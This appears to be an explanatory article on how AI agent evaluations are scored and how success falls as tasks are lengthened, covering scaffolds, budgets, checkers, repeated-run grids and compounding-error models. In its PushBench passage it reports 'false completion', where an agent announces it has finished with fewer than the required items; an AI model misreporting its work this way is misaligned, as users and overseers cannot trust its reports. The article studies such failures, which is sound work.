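# Testing AI agents on tasks of increasing length: target lengths, seeds and repeated runs

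## How an agent evaluation is run and scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by acting on a computer. It runs commands, queries databases or clicks through web pages, reads the results and decides what to do next. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator sets a task, lets the agent work and checks the result. Usually, the agent attempts each task in a fixed collection once, and its score is the share of tasks it solved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes and criticises this practice. In a length-controlled, repeated evaluation, the evaluator chooses how much work each task contains, using short and long versions of the same kind of task, and has the agent attempt each one more than once.

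### The agent and its scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called a scaffold or a harness, turns some of that text into actions. It also gives the model tools, keeps or discards earlier parts of the conversation, passes back error messages, and determines when to retry or stop. "Agent" means the model and the scaffold together, as it does in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and in the work of Bjarnason and colleagues.

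The definition matters because the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds on three collections of tasks, including 63 hard command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 in the scaffold OpenHands, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In a leaner scaffold, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Only one run per task counted towards the score, so chance could explain Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands, but it is a much less plausible explanation for GPT's 19-task lead in PI.

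Some causes were mundane. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 of its runs across two of the collections got stuck on a final command that never returned. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failing actions. This rule stopped 55 runs, including 48 in which the model Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit.

A score reported with only the model's name therefore omits other factors that affect it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports that used different scaffolds and gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark. In their account, a score depends on five things: the model, the scaffold, the environment in which the agent acts, the stopping rule, and the grading program.

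### A run, step by step

In an invented example task, a company's customer database contains N records with a wrong postcode, and an agent must correct all of them. The instruction describes the fault and gives the number of faulty records. The agent has one tool each for reading the database, looking up addresses and writing to the database.

Correcting one record is a *step*, meaning a unit of work that the task requires and that someone can check. The *target length*, N, is the number of steps the evaluator sets. One of the simplest ways to make a task longer is to add more records of the same kind.

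The run begins when the scaffold sends the model the instruction and a description of the tools. The model replies, perhaps with some reasoning and a request to read a record. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model for its next reply. Bjarnason and colleagues write this loop as a sequence of contexts, model responses and environment responses. The two scaffolds they studied keep the whole conversation, so the model's input grows with every turn. Other scaffolds shorten or summarise the conversation. The loop continues until the model signals that the work is finished or something else stops it.

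Each tool call is an *action*, and a step may take several. To correct one postcode, the agent may read the record, look up the address, write the new value and read the record again to check it. Correcting ten records might take one agent 30 actions, and another that loses its place and goes over the same records twice might take 70. The number of actions in a run is its *realized length*, which depends as much on the agent as on the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

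For that reason, sorting finished runs by how long they took does not show the effect of task length. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a family of models for operating a computer, very short runs tended to fail because the agent answered too early. Success peaked at a small number of actions and then fell steadily as runs grew longer. Li and colleagues found no consistent pattern. On Terminal-Bench 4, solved tasks took more calls to the model than failed ones in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scaffold, but on a collection of professional workflows they did so in only 1 of 21. A failed run may be short because the agent gave up early or long because it kept repeating the same steps. Target length avoids this problem because the evaluator sets it before the agent starts.

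Readers of the literature may misunderstand the word "step". *Fara-1.5* counts every action as a step, so its limit of 100 steps is a limit of 100 actions, however much work the task requires.

### What a budget does

An agent that has gone wrong may carry on indefinitely, so evaluators set a *budget*, a limit after which the run ends. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, covers limits on time, messages, turns, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and money. A run that reaches its limit is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". One turn, meaning one call to the model, often produces several messages, so a limit of 30 messages allows far fewer than 30 turns.

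The budget affects what a score means. Suppose that every correction in the database example needs at least one read and one write, and that the evaluator allows 100 actions at every target length. Correcting 100 records would then take at least 200 actions, so every agent would score zero at that length because of the budget. If the evaluator instead allows five actions per record, the limit rises from 50 actions for ten records to 500 for 100, and success means finishing the work within that limit.

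### How the checker decides

When a run ends, a *checker* (also called a grader or verifier) determines whether it succeeded. For the database task, the checker can be a short program that compares the final contents with a correct copy the agent never saw. The run passes if all N records are right and nothing else has changed. The agent's own report of its work doesn't affect the result. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the booking database.

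*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, the closest real counterpart to the invented task. PushBench tests whether agents keep going until they reach a required count. In one part, the agent must find N items of a given kind in a software repository. The checker counts distinct valid items, so an item submitted twice counts once, and it passes the run only if there are at least N. If the agent announces completion with fewer than N valid items, the run fails, and the paper calls this a false completion.

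The database example uses this strict all-or-nothing rule, but an evaluation could give partial credit instead. An agent that corrects 49 of 50 records scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.98 with partial credit. The choice matters more for longer lists, because the agent has more chances to make a mistake. Under either rule, the checker has to examine the content of each step, not just count the steps. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), a study of models that carry out written procedures, found that only 36.9% of outputs with exactly the right number of steps had every step correct.

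Checkers can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer-service task in which the user wanted two flight reservations cancelled and asked for the total cost of the others. The agent made all five expected tool calls, the database matched its target state, and the agent correctly reported $402 + $306 = $708. The checker failed the run because its expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. Such errors are not always rare. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark τ-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check, which proves that the task is solvable. In a length-controlled test, it makes sense to do this at each target length, because a task fault that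 appears only at N = 100 would look like a weakness of the agent.

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them a model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent, and the scaffold had then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Li and colleagues reran tasks after infrastructure failures, while *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure that identifies such runs from their logs and excludes them. An evaluator should decide how to handle such runs before seeing the results, because infrastructure has more time to break during long runs.

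### Why one number is not enough

An *instance* is one database with its own customers and its own N faulty records. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at that instance. If the evaluator restores the database and starts the same agent on it again, the new run is a *repeat*. These terms also vary between sources. Anthropic's guide uses "task" and "trial", and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "instance" and "sample".

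Suppose an agent succeeds in every run at 10 records, in 90% of runs at 25, in 60% at 50 and in 20% at 100. Its average over the four lengths is 67.5%. An evaluator who tested only the two shortest lengths would report 95%, and one who tested only the longest would report 20%. All three figures are accurate, but none describes the agent's performance unless the lengths tested are reported with it.

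Real differences can be about as large. On PushBench, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running models that newer ones have since replaced, solved many of the tasks that asked for 50 items but only three of the nine that asked for 100. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points for one model as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, and by less than 3 points for another. Comparing these two models only at five steps would have missed most of the difference between them.

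The other reason is chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to different actions later. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports a task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated runs with the same configuration and task, and in 42% of cases the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

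But the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 computer tasks five times, changing only the seed, the number that controls a task's random features, and 48 tasks received the same score every time. An evaluator cannot know in advance how much scores will vary between runs, and a single run per task cannot show this.

### The grid

To deal with both problems, the evaluator runs the database task at four target lengths, with nine different databases at each length and three runs on each database. The full set of runs is the *grid*, and all of one agent's runs at one target length form a *cell*.

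| Target length (records) | Databases | Runs per database | Runs in the cell | Records to correct in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 270 |
| 25 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 675 |
| 50 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 1,350 |
| 100 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 2,700 |
| All lengths | 36 | 3 | 108 | 4,995 |

Each agent needs 4 × 9 × 3 = 108 runs, and a comparison of two agents needs 216. The repository part of PushBench has the same four target lengths and the same nine instances at each, but its main experiments used only one run per instance in each condition. That is enough to show the effect of length clearly, but not whether the failures at 100 items came from instances the agent would always fail or from bad luck on instances it could often solve.

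With repeats, the evaluator can begin to tell these apart. The evaluator calculates the pass rate for each instance and then averages over instances, as in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Suppose that at 50 records the agent succeeds in all three runs on three databases, in two runs on two, in one run on two, and in none on the remaining two. It has then succeeded in 15 of 27 runs, or 56%. With only one run per database, the same agent could have scored anything from three out of nine to seven out of nine. The agent succeeded at least once on seven databases, which measures what it can do in three tries. It succeeded every time on three, which measures how often a user could count on it three times in a row. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed this stricter standard for work such as customer service.

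An evaluator can compare the four cells in a grid of this kind to see how success depends on length. The grid also shows how much a result would change if someone made the runs again. The repeats show how much the same agent varies on the same database, and the nine databases show how much the result depends on which records the agent happened to get.

The cost of an evaluation depends on how much work the runs involve, as well as how many there are. The four cells contain equal numbers of runs, but the cell at 100 records holds 2,700 of the 4,995 corrections. The scaffold also affects the cost. Li and colleagues paid $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task for GPT-6 Astra in PI and $19.94 in another scaffold, where it scored eight points lower. Published benchmarks are little help in planning a budget. None of the eight agent-benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined gave the cost of running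 the models in any form.

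## How a task is made longer on purpose

A grid of runs requires task lengths to be set in advance, so the evaluator has to decide what to count as length and what to add to a short task to make it longer. Both choices affect how to interpret a fall in success.

### What counts as length

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that a "long" task can mean: the fewest actions that would complete it, the number of milestones that can be checked, the longest chain of milestones that build on each other, the duration of the agent's run, and the amount of earlier text in the model's context. These tend to rise together in tasks taken from real work, but a task can be long in one sense and short in another. For example, renaming a hundred unrelated files involves a lot of work with almost no dependence between steps, while moving a program to a new data format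 may take only four stages, each of which needs the one before.

*Required length* is a property of the task. In the database example, it is N, the number of records to correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the *intrinsic horizon* (H\*), which is the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. An evaluator can obtain it from an expert's demonstration, a solver program or a formal specification. In the paper's example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions from search to checkout, however many a particular agent uses.

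H\* depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only read and write one record at a time, correcting ten postcodes takes at least 20 actions. With a tool that runs database queries, it might take three or four, although the agent still has to get ten records right. Counting steps avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

*Realized length* is a property of a run. It can be measured in actions, tokens or clock time, but none of these reliably indicates how much work the agent got done. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent whose job was to ask a colleague where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. The agent sent its question to the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, and its only outside effects were a renamed account and the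 misdirected message.

The research organisation METR bases its scale of AI progress on the time a human expert needs for a task, which can put very different tasks on one axis. But as Peng and colleagues point out, two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ in how many steps they contain, how much the steps depend on each other and how hard each step is for an agent. Human time is useful for describing a task, but an evaluator can't use it to work out what to add to make the task longer.

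### Why realized length cannot be the controlled variable

Any evaluation that logs actions can also be used to plot success against realized length, without further runs. *Fara-1.5*, published in June 2026, reports that success falls as realized length increases for models of all three sizes tested, and falls more steeply on the harder collections of web tasks. This pattern alone does not show that length makes the models fail.

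Other plots in the same work suggest different explanations. Harder tasks took more actions, so the long runs include a larger share of hard tasks. Many failed runs ended at the 100-action limit, so failure itself made runs longer. The smallest model took more actions on average than the largest, but on tasks that all three models solved, the models' successful runs were about equally long. So the smaller models' runs were longer mainly because more of them failed.

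Suppose an agent attempts the same ten-record database task 100 times, with a limit of 100 actions per run. In 70 runs it finishes correctly within 45 actions. In the other 30 it misreads the address format at the start and keeps trying until it reaches the limit. Success is 100% among runs of up to 45 actions and 0% among runs of 100, even though the task had ten records every time.

Other quantities that arise during a run have the same problem. Peng and colleagues discuss a benchmark of very long software tasks in which none of the 71 runs with a compressed conversation history passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without compression. Compression may have caused those failures, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it.

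### Four ways to set a target length

**Asking for more items.** The evaluator asks for N items of the same kind, as in the database task and in PushBench. A larger N adds work, but the steps need not depend on each other. *SkillHorizon* (2026) compares five workload sizes, the largest about 16 times the smallest. Averaged over five models, agents in six environments completed more goals as the workload grew, but a smaller share of those required. The share of runs that completed less than a quarter of their goals rose from 2.3% to 47.1%.

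One way to lengthen a task is to chain operations so that each uses the result of an earlier one. Keeping a running sum of a list of numbers is about the simplest example. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) chains up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services. The researchers built each chain forwards, designing every new subtask around the state that a successful run had left. Some later subtasks need an identifier that the server issues only during an earlier one. To confirm such a link, the researchers replayed the solution to the last subtask alone, from the original state, and required that it fail.

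Across 19 models, the success rate was 93% on single subtasks and 74% on chains of 20 subtasks, excluding chains that no model passed. Including those chains lowers the second figure to 61%. But successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of only 14 calls. The subtasks have few links between them, and the instruction gives one compressed goal centred on the last subtask, so an agent can skip earlier work that nothing later depends on. A chain with a nominal length of 20 may therefore require fewer than 20 steps. Evaluators should count only the steps that the checker or a later step needs.

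**Inserting sub-steps.** Wang, Bai and colleagues call this *depth extension*. The evaluator adds steps between the existing ones, and even an ideal agent must be unable to skip them. In one of their examples the agent has to make a log file writable. In the longer version it must first make the file read-only and verify that it has done so. If s is the extension level, with s = 1 for the original task, then

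H\*(s) = H\*(1) + Δ(s),

where Δ(s), the number of added actions, grows with s. Each level typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task and may add two or three filtering operations to a database task.

**Joining independent tasks.** In *breadth extension*, the evaluator combines s separate tasks into one. The intrinsic horizon is then the sum of the parts plus an overhead:

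H\*(s) = H\*₁ + H\*₂ + … + H\*ₛ + ε(s).

The overhead ε(s), which is zero or more, covers actions needed only because the tasks are combined, such as checking that stacking some cubes has not displaced a cylinder placed earlier. In one combined web task, the agent must find out what customers say about a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost.

### What happened to success in HORIZON

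Wang, Bai and colleagues used depth and breadth extension to build HORIZON, a benchmark they presented in April 2026. It has more than 700 tasks in four domains. They collected over 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The methods and levels below come from the HORIZON website, and the results come from the paper.

| Domain | Method | Levels | Success as the level rose |
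|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Breadth | 1–4 | Collapsed at very low levels |
| Operating system | Depth | 1–8 | Moderate until later levels, then a sharp drop |
| Database queries | Depth | 1–8 | Moderate until later levels, then a sharp drop |
| Simulated robot arms | Breadth | 1–5 | Fell steeply from the first extension |

In the first three domains, the gap between the two models narrowed once success rates had collapsed. A test with only very long tasks would have shown little difference between them.

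In the paper's robot-arm tests, GPT-5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% over four increasing task lengths, and Claude's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. GPT-5's percentages match 25, 11, 7 and 2 successes in 27 attempts, so each probably comes from nine tasks run three times. At the third length, the standard deviation across GPT-5's three runs was 23 percentage points, almost as large as the score itself, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain even though the overall fall is clear.

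The comparison between domains is weaker. The two domains where performance collapsed early used breadth extension, and the two where it held up longer used depth extension, so the extension method may explain the difference just as well as the domain does. One level also adds a different amount of work in each domain. In the robot tasks, the model writes its whole plan before the arms move, so it cannot see a dropped cube and correct for it, as an agent in the usual loop of acting and observing might.

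For the web and operating-system domains, Wang, Bai and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. This ensures that the short versions are solvable, but the model may have solved some of them by luck. If an evaluator used those baseline runs as the score at the shortest length, that score would be too high, and part of the drop at longer lengths would come from the selection rather than the added length. Running the selected short tasks again and using the new scores avoids this problem.

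### What three joined tasks should score

Joining tasks lowers success even when the agent does each of them as well as before. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of three tasks 90% of the time, and failing at one makes failing at another neither more nor less likely. It then completes all three in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73% of runs. The drop from 90% to 73% involves no loss of skill. If the agent completes the joined task in only 50% of runs, the missing 23 points need a further explanation, and an effect of length is one candidate.

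Peng and colleagues want evaluators to make this comparison before they speak of a "long-horizon failure". Their *product baseline* multiplies the success rates of the parts, which the evaluator measures separately with the same agent and from matching starting points. For stages that build on each other, each rate is the chance of passing a stage when the earlier ones are already correctly in place. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the baseline divided by the observed success rate. In the example this is ln(0.729/0.5), or about 0.38. A residual of zero means that the observed rate equals the baseline, and a positive one means that the agent did worse than the baseline, but the residual doesn't show why.

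The baseline assumes that failures are unrelated. If all three tasks fail in the same 10% of runs, perhaps because a server is down, the agent completes the joined task 90% of the time. If no two tasks fail in the same run, the agent completes the joined task only 70% of the time. An agent that completes each task 90% of the time can therefore score anywhere from 70% to 90% on the joined task without getting worse at any part. If it scores below 70%, it must have done worse on at least one part than it did on that task alone. An evaluator can check for this more directly by scoring each part inside the joined run and comparing it with the same task done separately.

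When some tasks are harder than others, the predicted success rate also depends on whether one multiplies or averages first. Suppose one joined task has three parts that the agent always solves, and another has three parts that it solves 60% of the time each. Multiplying within each joined task gives 100% and 0.6³ = 22%, which average 61%. Averaging the parts first gives 80%, and then multiplying gives 0.8³ = 51%. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply within each joined task before averaging over tasks.

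Agents can also beat the baseline. On the chains of 20 subtasks, Wan and colleagues found a success rate 33 percentage points above the product of the subtasks' separate rates. Some of this difference may arise because agents were free to skip subtasks. The product also doesn't account for the chance that an agent notices an error and repairs it later in the run.

In HORIZON's robot tasks, however, success fell too far to be explained by compounding of unrelated errors. Even five tasks with a 92.6% success rate each would give 68% together, but GPT-5 had already fallen to 40.7% at the second of the four lengths. The tasks all use the same three cubes, so moving one can spoil an earlier result, which may make the parts harder in combination than alone.

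### What else changes with the length

Adding steps nearly always changes something else about the task as well.

**Input size.** If each action in the database task adds 500 tokens to the conversation and each record takes three actions, ten records produce 15,000 tokens and 100 records produce 150,000. A failure at the 90th record might then come from the amount of text the model has to handle. A benchmark can study this effect separately by keeping the task the same and enlarging its environment. *LOCA-bench* (2026) does this with changes such as adding more courses to a simulated university system. According to *Context as an Environment* (2026), the benchmark has seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of environment content.

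In *AgentLongBench*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) control the input more tightly by not letting the tested model act. A program plays a game in which it must identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round it queries a search tool, makes a guess and learns which attributes were right. The researchers cut the record at the end of a round to reach a chosen length, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The tested model reads the record and answers a question about it, so its mistakes cannot make the input longer. Scores generally fell with length, though at very different rates. GPT-4.1 scored below 30 at one million tokens, while Grok 4.1 was still above 50 at two million.

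The same benchmark also shows how little a token count alone says about difficulty. Fang and colleagues produced one version with short tool outputs and hundreds of rounds, and another with long outputs and fewer rounds. These are GPT-4.1's results when both versions were 128,000 tokens long:

| Tool outputs | Question about | Tokens the model must cover to find the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
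| Long | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short | Tool outputs | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Long | Tool outputs | 11,440 | 25.3% |

With the total length fixed, accuracy still ranged from 25% to 68%, falling as the evidence became more spread out. The questions also differed, so the spread of the evidence may not be the whole cause.

A longer task may also contain harder parts. A list of 100 addresses is more likely than a list of ten to include a very awkward one, even if the average address is no harder. In chains, the final step may differ at every length. In APIFlow-Bench, a chain of seven ends with the seventh subtask and a chain of eight with the eighth, so a dip at one length may only mean that its last subtask is hard. Wan and colleagues therefore rely on the overall trend and do not interpret single lengths.

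**Wording and the final answer.** A joined task needs a longer instruction and often asks for several answers. The agent can do all the work and still leave out an answer or give it in the wrong form. In 77% of the failed APIFlow-Bench runs, again excluding the chains that no agent passed, the agent had put the service in the correct state and went wrong only in delivering the result.

Joining tasks into one run changes what the agent can do, even if the action budget grows in proportion. Suppose an evaluator allows 50 actions for each of three separate tasks and 150 when they are joined into one run. In the joined run, the agent can use 100 actions on the hardest task, which no separate run allowed. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting one comparison with equal budgets per stage and another with equal totals, where possible.

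### Prefix-comparable tasks

An evaluator can hold many of these things constant by building the long task on the short one. Two tasks are *prefix-comparable* if the shorter is exactly the first part of the longer. Both start from the same state, with the same tools and the same budget per step, and they contain the same steps in the same order until the shorter one ends. The instructions differ only in the stopping point.

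For the database task, the evaluator can create one database with 100 numbered faulty records and assign the agent the first 10, 25, 50 or all 100, so that each shorter task is part of the longer ones. The example grid in the previous section does not do this, because it uses 36 different databases. The evaluator could do it with the same 108 runs by using nine databases with 100 faulty records each, and resetting and reusing them at all four lengths.

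The order of work has to be fixed too. An agent free to choose its own order may leave the awkward addresses until last, and the first ten records it corrects will then differ between lengths. Handing out the records one at a time prevents this. The evaluator should also save a copy of the database after the tenth record, since the agent might later damage a correct entry. The evaluator can then compare the copy saved during a 100-record run with the result of a ten-record run.

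The four ways of lengthening a task differ in how easily they meet the definition:

| Method | What the longer task adds | Is the short task its first part? |
|---|---|---|
| More items | Further items of the same kind | Yes, if the order is fixed |
| Chaining | Operations that use earlier results | Yes, if the agent cannot skip the earlier ones |
| Depth extension | Steps between the existing ones | Usually not |
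| Breadth extension | Further whole tasks | Yes, if they come afterwards and leave the first task's result alone |

In HORIZON's "nested task sets", the set at each level contains all the tasks from the level below, plus longer ones. A longer task need not begin with any of the shorter ones. If an agent does better on the short tasks, its average over the combined set will be higher than its success rate on the longer tasks. For example, an agent that solves all of ten short tasks and half of ten longer ones scores 75% on the combined set, but 50% on the longer tasks.

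Even when a short task and a long one are prefix-comparable, an agent may behave differently on the part they share. An agent that knows it has 100 records to correct may check its work less carefully from the first record, or write a script when it would have corrected ten records by hand.

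## How success falls with length when every step is equally risky

The product baseline multiplies the success rates of a task's parts. When the parts are n steps of the same kind, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, the product is pⁿ. This is the simplest model of how success falls with length because it uses only one number, p, for each agent.

### From one step to many

Suppose an agent corrects any record in the database task with probability 0.99. Each record multiplies the share of error-free runs by 0.99, which leaves 98% after two records and 90% after ten. To find the length at which the success rate has fallen to a chosen level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

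H(s) = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, prove this formula under two assumptions. Steps succeed independently with a constant probability, and the agent never corrects an error. The formula gives these lengths, rounded to whole steps:

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 69 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
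| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 21 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 105 | 10 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the horizon about ten times as long. High reliability is still hard to reach, since an agent that completes half of its 693-step tasks can complete 99% of tasks only if they are about ten steps long.

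The steep fall also depends on the scoring rule. A wrong postcode doesn't affect the other records, so with partial credit an agent with p = 0.99 would average 0.99 at every length. If each step uses the result of the one before, as in a running sum, an error makes every later step wrong, and the average share of correct steps in a 100-step task is 63%. Under the strict rule, which requires every step to be correct, the success rate at 100 steps is 37% in both cases.

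The value of p depends on what the evaluator counts as a step. If looking up an address and writing it to the database counted as two equally risky steps, the same agent would have p = 0.995 and a 50% horizon of 138 steps, which is still 69 records. Horizons in steps are therefore comparable only between agents doing the same kind of step.

### Two agents half a point apart

Agent A gets 99.0% of steps right and agent B gets 99.5%. The last column shows each agent's expected number of passes in 27 runs at that length, as in the example grid.

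| Target length | Agent A | Agent B | Gap in points | Expected passes, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 4.7 | 24 and 26 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24.0 | 10 and 16 |
| 138 | 25% | 50% | 25.1 | 7 and 14 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 7.5 | 0 and 2 |

An evaluator who used only 10-step tasks would probably conclude that the agents were about equally good. With only 500-step tasks, the evaluator would probably conclude that neither could do the work, even though B is still 12 times as likely as A to succeed at that length. Measuring that ratio would take far more than 27 runs.

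The gap is widest at intermediate lengths. A makes twice as many errors as B, so its success rate is roughly the square of B's. If B succeeds with probability x, the gap is x − x², which peaks at 25 percentage points when x is one half. The length that best separates these two agents is therefore B's 50% horizon, 138 steps.

### When the agent repairs some errors

An agent may notice a wrong postcode and fix it. Let r be the share of errors it corrects in time, meaning before a later step relies on them or the run ends. Each step then leaves an uncorrected error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the horizon becomes

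H(s) = ln(s) / ln[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)].

Repairing a fraction r of errors lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1/(1 − r). For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is 69 steps without repair, 138 if it repairs half its errors and 693 if it repairs 90% of them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs half its errors has the same success curve as one that gets 99.5% right and repairs none, so an evaluator needs a record of each step to tell them apart.

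A very high r can make very long tasks possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system makes a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move, showing it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It then samples further answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, so most wrong answers are never played.

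A model that errs once in 1,000 moves has about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of finishing without voting. If the errors are independent, voting cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, equivalent to r = 0.999999, and raises the chance of finishing to 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, though some moves were harder than the formula assumes and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format.

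Agents that have to find their own mistakes may do much worse. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error. These runs can't be used to estimate r, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after a repair. They do show that noticing a problem and repairing it are different abilities. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that catching the first error matters more for long tasks than making errors less often. In the formula, halving the error rate has the same effect as repairing half the errors, so the choice depends on which is easier.

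The formula fails if repairs happen together. For example, an agent might check the whole database at the end of a randomly chosen half of its runs, and fix every error when it does. It would repair half its errors on average, so with p = 0.99 the formula would predict an 8% success rate at 500 records. The actual rate would be just over 50%, because every run with a final check would succeed.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent changes a correct record to a wrong one with probability f, the effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r) + pf. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.5, an f of 0.5% brings the error rate back to almost 1%, which cancels the benefit of the repairs. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck a running total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3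 models, which reason before answering, barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

Finally, the formula does not account for how long an error lasts. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step of an error-free run has a 3% chance of introducing an error. While the error remains, each step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing the error, about 60% do.

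Here the agent eventually repairs five errors in six, since 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 0.83. With r = 0.83, the simple formula gives 61%, so it works well when repairs are quick. If the chances of repair and irreversible failure were both 50 times smaller, the agent would still eventually repair five errors in six, but only 16% of runs would be error-free after 100 steps because most errors would still be unrepaired.

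### The same model in human time

Real tasks rarely come as a list of equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length by the time a human needs for the task instead. Ord's hypothesis is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human minute of the task. Its success rate is then

success rate = 2^(−t/T),

where t is the human time and T is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. This is pⁿ with a minute as the step. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. One 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks that the agent must all complete.

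The data came from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord fitted the half-life curve to six agents' results and found that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. Ord did not compare the two curves with a formal statistical test.

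If every step is equally risky, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes and its 99% horizon 51 seconds. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while equal risk at every step implies a factor of about three.

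The 99% figure is an extrapolation that nobody has checked. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Ord also cautioned that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, and that the average of several half-life curves is not itself a half-life curve. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. At one hour it succeeds at 25% of the first kind and 84% of the second, or 55% overall. Squaring the overall rate predicts 30% at two hours, but the actual figure is 38%, because most of the successes come from the easier kind. The overall failure rate per minute therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

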